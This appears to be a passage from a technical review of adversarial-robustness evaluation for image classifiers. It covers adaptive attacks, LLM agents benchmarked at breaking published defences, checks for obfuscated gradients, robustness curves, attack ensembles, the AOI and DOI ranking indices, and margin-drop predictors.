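The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so a lower figure for one defence may only mean that a better team attacked it. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, all of which had survived their own developers' adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks are therefore a poor way to rank many defences, though they are better than a fixed attack for testing one claim. In practice, the attacks on the self-ensemble needed no new research ideas. Zhang and colleagues describe breaking defences today as mainly a matter of applying known techniques rigorously until the defence breaks or the attacker has tried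 everything.

### Whether AI agents can write the attacks

If breaking a defence mostly means applying known techniques, software might be able to do it. Carlini and colleagues tested this with AI agents, language models that can write and run code. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences and added 24 from a self-study course, which had rewritten real defences to be easy to analyse. The agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images within the usual ℓ∞ budgets. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

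An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real implementations, though one caption in the paper gives 9 instead of 6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the real implementations. The attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

The agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a standard form, made 22 of them differentiable, got a one-step gradient attack to work on 13, and got a full iterative attack to work on 11. Old code caused many failures, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an early machine-learning library. The agent never found a remedy when a defence's gradients pointed in useless directions. In one case it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels.

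These agents had therefore automated the routine work but not the part that makes an attack adaptive. That supports Tramèr and colleagues, but only for the models of early 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the success rates are probably out of date. The task also suits automation, because a short program can check whether the altered images stay within the budget and fool the classifier.

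Even a much better agent would not immediately solve the ranking problem, because a ranking needs figures with small and similar errors, whereas halving a defence's accuracy is enough to refute a strong claim. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a success in their benchmark is not a definitive break, since they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences.

### Warning signs

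Before designing a new attack, evaluators can look for signs that the existing one has failed. The best-known sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker has more information, so a better black-box result suggests that the gradients are misleading. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats low accuracy under black-box attacks and high accuracy under white-box attacks as a strong indication of obfuscated gradients. The k-winners-take-all network showed this pattern under Square Attack. But Square Attack also beats APGD on adversarially trained MNIST networks that remain fairly robust. A better black-box result therefore shows that the white-box accuracy figure is too high, but not necessarily that the defence is worthless.

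Another check is to increase ε until the attack has to succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so on a balanced ten-class test set its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Any higher figure means the attack failed. The ResNet-20 in *Busting the Paper Ballot* is an extreme example because it kept some accuracy at ε = 255/255.

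Evaluators can also run the attack for longer. If more steps or restarts keep lowering the accuracy, the search has not converged and the figure is still too high. For example, the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network under Square Attack fell from 20.44% to 8.0%. A stable figure is less informative, because the figure also stays the same when the attack is stuck. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, five restarts and every step size gave the same wrong result with the CE loss. Counting the zeros in the gradient would have revealed the problem.

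Passing all such checks does not prove that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating five common signs of obfuscated gradients as a complete test. They focus on defences that inject noise into the network, and argue that the signs do not cover every case. The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence for a robustness figure than the presence of one is against it.

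### The checks on an oscillatory network

The 2026 defence by Habibi and colleagues shows how to apply these checks and how hard they can be to interpret. Their network uses artificial oscillators, units whose states rotate and pull neighbouring units towards a consistent pattern. The oscillators start in random states, so the model is randomised. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and it is never adversarially trained. Habibi and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 76.63% over five trained models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack-rand, which is 5.34 points above DiffPure's figure.

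They ran several further attacks on a model with 86.81% clean accuracy:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The PGD results look reasonable. Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, and doubling the steps for the last time lowers it by only 0.41 points. Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack-rand, which Habibi and colleagues correctly say is expected when gradients are informative.

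For the transfer attack, however, Habibi and colleagues created adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and gave them to the oscillatory network. This attack used no information about the defence, yet it left accuracy six points lower than AutoAttack-rand did. They acknowledge that AutoAttack-rand should not be taken as the worst case and say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

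Their caution is justified, and the data support the stronger conclusion that the model they tested has a robust accuracy of at most about 70.6%, slightly below DiffPure's 71.29%. This doesn't show which defence is better, because DiffPure's figure doesn't include the same transfer attack. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks would probably lower the 70.6% figure further.

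This reversal does not occur for the oscillatory network without predictive pretraining, whose accuracy was 64.98% under AutoAttack-rand and 67.05% under the transfer attack. Pretraining therefore added 11.65 points under AutoAttack-rand but only 3.54 under the transfer attack. Some of the apparent gain under AutoAttack-rand may come from gradients that are harder for the attack to use.

In their experiments, a version of the network with fixed starting states had 76.81% robust accuracy, so the high figure does not depend on randomness. Because this version is deterministic, they could easily test it further with the standard AutoAttack ensemble, including APGD-DLR-T. An adaptive attacker could then try replacing the oscillators with a simpler component when computing gradients, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax.

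## How rankings change with perturbation size and norm

Even a perfect attack measures robustness only at the budget ε the evaluator chose. A network that leads at 8/255 may trail at 4/255 or 16/255. A stronger attack can correct a wrong figure at the chosen ε, but it can't give one ranking that holds at every ε if the true ranking changes.

Suppose the smallest changes that make network P misclassify four test images have sizes 2, 4, 6 and 10, in units of 1/255, while network Q needs a change of size 5 on every image. At ε = 4/255, Q withstands the attack on all four images and P on two. At ε = 8/255, Q withstands it on none and P on one. The ranking reverses between the two budgets even though all four robustness figures are exact.

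### Robustness curves that cross

A robustness curve plots a network's robust accuracy against the perturbation size ε. It starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and never rises as ε grows. An evaluation at one ε, such as the 8/255 that Croce and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, gives one point on it. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the whole curve, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used such curves to compare 16 defences under 15 attacks.

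Most researchers continued to report robustness at a single perturbation size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three large machine-learning conferences. Twelve gave results for only one ε, and only five covered a wide range of values.

Risse and colleagues also prove that crossings can be as frequent as one likes. For any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Crossings also occur on real data. They tested small CIFAR-10 networks from four training methods with PGD, and their error rates correspond to these robust accuracies:

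| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. PGD may have missed some adversarial examples, but on ordinary networks the resulting error is usually much smaller than the 19-point gap between the top two rows at 8/255.

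Developers can also tune a defence to a fixed ε. If training moves the decision boundary just beyond the benchmark's ε, the network scores well at that ε but much worse at slightly larger values. Risse and colleagues found a bend near the training ε in the curves of two networks, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and consider the bend a possible sign of this.

Changing the norm can also reorder networks, as a linear two-class classifier illustrates. If its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector for ℓ2, or by the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞. Switching norms therefore multiplies all of one classifier's distances by the same factor, which stretches or squeezes its curve without changing the shape. The factor differs between classifiers,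 so two curves that cross under ℓ2 may not cross under ℓ∞. Deep networks are less regular, so the shape of the curve may change too.

### Searching for the smallest successful change

One way to draw a robustness curve is to repeat a fixed-ε attack at many budgets. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB searches directly for the smallest successful change and returns one distance per image. The share of images with a distance above ε gives the robust accuracy at that ε. The attack may miss a smaller change, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

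In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues used such curves to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. For attacks that need a fixed ε, such as APGD, they added a search over ε.

To score the attacks, they take the smallest change that any of them found for each image. The curve for these distances is the attack frontier, the tightest estimate the whole pool can give. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call this score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

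AOI(a) = (C · E − A_a) / (C · E − A_frontier)

C is the network's clean accuracy, and E is the smallest ε at which the frontier reaches zero. A_a and A_frontier are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier between ε = 0 and ε = E. C · E is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds within that range. Such an attack therefore scores 0, and one that matches the frontier scores 1.

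The area under a curve equals the average distance over all test images, counting images the network already misclassifies as 0 and distances above E as E. Suppose E is 10 and one attack on network P finds changes of size 2, 4, 8 and 10 for four images, while another finds 3, 4, 6 and 10. The frontier takes the smaller change for each image, giving 2, 4, 6 and 10, with an average of 5.5. The attacks average 6 and 5.75. Each attack's score is E minus its average, divided by E minus the frontier's average, so the scores are 4/4.5 = 0.89 and 4.25/4.5 = 0.94.

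APGD did very well on this test even though it was not designed for it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, its targeted and untargeted versions took the top two places, with average scores of 97.6% and 97.5%. But its score depended heavily on the implementation. Under ℓ1, the original code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART makes five restarts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the search reached small budgets.

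On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the CE loss, while AdvLib uses DLR by default. The difference in loss may not fully explain the gap, since the two implementations performed similarly on CIFAR-10.

### A version of APGD that adjusts the radius

Repeating APGD at different budgets uses many queries, so Scionis and colleagues adapted it to look for a small perturbation in a single run. Their version, APGD_min, gives each image its own radius and adjusts it during the run.

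The attack uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, much as FAB does, and sets the starting radius from that estimate. If a step produces a misclassified image, the attack shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far; otherwise it enlarges the radius. These adjustments shrink along a cosine curve over the run, so the search first moves back and forth across the boundary and then settles near it.

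APGD_min scales its step size in proportion to the radius. At its checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example, whereas the original APGD returns to the point with the highest loss. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions otherwise match the original APGD, and the ℓ1 version keeps the special rules of ℓ1-APGD.

### Choosing an ensemble within a query limit

Scionis and colleagues combined APGD_min with six other minimum-norm attacks and ran them on 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Every attack had up to 1,000 queries per run. Besides the basic run, they tried five random restarts where the attack allowed them, and targeted runs against the nine most probable wrong classes. They recorded the best distance after every ten queries so they could later calculate what any combination of shorter runs would have found.

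A greedy procedure then builds the ensemble, starting with no attacks. At each stage, it compares every permitted way of adding a run or extending an existing one, and adds the option with the largest gain in average AOI per extra query. For example, a gain of 2 points for 200 queries ranks above a gain of 5 points for 1,000. Scionis and colleagues stopped the procedure at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue later.

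The ensembles were built on 17 of the defences and tested on the other 13. Average AOI on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks was not specific to the first group.

Under ℓ∞, the largest ensemble uses 7,500 of its 12,000 queries for APGD_min, 4,300 with the DLR loss and 3,200 with CE. It uses only 100 for a targeted run, whereas targeted runs account for most of AutoAttack's strength on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

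### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

The table gives averages for the 13 held-out models, with 12,000 queries for the ensembles. The usual perturbation budgets for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Norm | AOI, AutoAttack | AOI, ensemble | Ensemble's robust accuracy at the usual budget | Models on which the ensemble is at least as strong there |
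|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

AutoAttack is still stronger at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, by at most 0.9 points. One reason may be that the ensemble has no targeted runs. Another is that the greedy procedure optimises the whole curve, while AutoAttack uses all its computation at one ε.

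The AOI comparison is less direct because AutoAttack does not return minimum distances. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below the line between two budgets, the line makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

Under ℓ2, the ensemble's largest gain was on an ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Three of the five held-out ImageNet models, all three trained for ℓ∞, account for about two thirds of the total ℓ2 gain. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained only for ℓ2, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points at ε = 0.5. AutoAttack's ℓ2 figures therefore seem reliable for networks trained for ℓ2, but less so for ImageNet networks trained for ℓ∞.

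These errors barely affect the ranking, while changing ε affects it much more. Across all ten ImageNet models at the usual ℓ2 budget, replacing AutoAttack with the ensemble swaps only two neighbouring models, whose scores differ by at most two images under either method.

The query counts of AutoAttack and the largest ensemble are hard to compare. At the usual perturbation budget, AutoAttack used between 192 and about 7,000 queries per image, depending on which held-out model it attacked. The largest ensemble always uses 12,000, but it gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

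### A ranking without a chosen ε

To rank defences over the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier. For each image, they take the distance that the attack ensemble found on every network and keep the largest. The result describes an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares a network's area with that of the frontier:

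DOI(f) = A_f / A_defence frontier

For networks P and Q, the frontier distances are 5, 5, 6 and 10, which average 6.5. P's distances average 5.5 and Q's average 5, so dividing each by 6.5 gives P a score of 0.85 and Q a score of 0.77.

DOI has the same denominator for every network, so ranking by DOI gives the same order as ranking by average distance. Adding a network to the pool can change all the scores without changing the order of the networks already in it, though a new attack can change that order.

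The DOI avoids choosing one ε by giving equal weight to every ε up to the end of the frontier. Its main weakness is that a network with a higher DOI can be less robust at the perturbation sizes a user expects. In the example, P has the higher DOI, but Q is far more robust at 4/255 and is the better choice for anyone who expects only changes of that size. A few images with very large distances can also raise the average without making a network safer at the budgets its users care about. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where along the curve a network is robust, and advise users to consider which part matters to them.

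### How much the order changes

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. The budgets cover a wide range, and many of the networks have similar scores. Under ℓ2, for example, eleven of the CIFAR-10 networks have DOI scores between 54% and 61%, so a small difference can move a network several places. Some of the moves are probably due to sampling error, since the evaluation used 1,000 images.

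A defence with a large lead at one budget can fall behind at a larger one. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues has 71.1% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues has 58.9%, but the order reverses at larger budgets. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one such reversal beyond the usual budget, between two ImageNet models with 53.9% and 45.2% robust accuracy at 4/255.

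For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, ranking models at the usual budget of 8/255 gives almost the same order as ranking them by DOI. Apart from ties, the orders differ only in the top five. A network by Gowal and colleagues is third at 8/255, with 66.5% against 67.8% for the two leaders, but has the highest DOI. Its curve must therefore cross both of theirs. Either the curves cross below 8/255, or the single reversal that Scionis and colleagues report is not the only one. On ImageNet, the model that leads by a single image at 4/255 is fourth by DOI. The choice of ε thus most affects the top places, which developers compete for.

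The norm affects the rankings much more than the perturbation size does. This table gives DOI scores and ranks for five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change, regardless of how much each one changes.

| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
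| Rade and colleagues | ℓ2 | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
| Zhong and colleagues | ℓ0 | 72.2% (1st) | 17.3% (18th) | 19.9% (18th) | 13.5% (18th) |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |

Each of the first four networks ranks first under the norm it was trained for, and some do badly under other norms. Training for three norms at once gives more even results, but only 15th place under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, where all ten models were trained for ℓ∞, the same three models by Singh and colleagues are in the top four under every norm. Much of the disagreement between the CIFAR-10 rankings therefore comes from comparing networks trained for different threat models.

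Scionis and colleagues suggest that developers can reject a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. The new defence would then also rank lower under the 12,000-query ensemble, but the true order could differ because another attack might do much more damage to the established defence.

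This risk is greatest for defences with misleading gradients. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues say it does not evaluate such defences faithfully. An AOI close to 100% doesn't rule out the problem, because the index compares an attack only with others in the pool. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would be an obvious addition.

### Predicting which networks weaken under a stronger attack

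Full curves and long attacks take a lot of computation, so a quick test for which networks need them would help. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for one. "Budget" in the title means the number of attack steps, and the main experiment keeps ε fixed at 0.25 under ℓ2.

Tests on 42 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn an image into features), each with an added linear classifier, showed that accuracy after a short attack can be very misleading. Of the images it had originally classified correctly, one vision transformer still got 60.1% right after 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% after 200 steps. Another encoder lost just 2 points with the same increase in steps.

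For each image, they follow the margin between the correct class and the wrong class that scored highest before the attack. Let M be this margin on the original image, and let L be the largest drop within ε that the gradient predicts if the network is linear nearby. D₁ is the actual drop after one full-size gradient step, and D_k the largest drop that k-step PGD or the single step achieves. They then define three margin-drop coordinates:

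- slack = M / L
- shortfall = (L − D₁) / L
- drift = (D_k − D₁) / L

The remaining margin, divided by L, is slack + shortfall − 1 − drift, and the attack fails as long as this is positive. Suppose M is 3, L is 2, a single step lowers the margin by 1.2 and ten steps lower it by 2.6. Slack is then 1.5, shortfall is 0.4 and drift is 0.7, which leaves 0.2, so the attack fails. Only drift depends on the number of steps. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, drift rises to 1.0 and the total falls to −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

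An encoder's median drift after 10 steps was a good predictor of how much accuracy it lost between 10 and 200 steps. When Huang and colleagues ranked the encoders on both measures, the rank correlation was 0.811, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Accuracy after 10 steps had a correlation of −0.006 with the same loss. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points, while choosing those with the highest accuracy would find five.

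The result also holds for APGD. Drift measured with 10-step PGD had a correlation of 0.833 with the accuracy lost between 10 and 100 steps of APGD-CE. Drift therefore indicates which encoders lose the most accuracy under a longer attack, but not which are the most robust at the end, because an encoder with low drift may have had low accuracy from the start.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues measured drift with 50 steps at one ε, then calculated how many of the surviving images failed at a larger ε. The correlation between drift and these failures averaged 0.615 over ten pairs of ε values, so drift also partly predicts a steep fall in the robustness curve. Drift predicted failures poorly between ε = 0.30 and 0.40, where most encoders fail anyway.

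It is unclear whether drift would help with the networks on a robustness leaderboard, because the 42 encoders had no adversarial training. Huang and colleagues also tested four robust encoders, but none lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, so there was no loss to predict. The budget of 0.25 is a twelfth of the ℓ2 budget that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet, so a fair test on robust networks would need a much larger budget.
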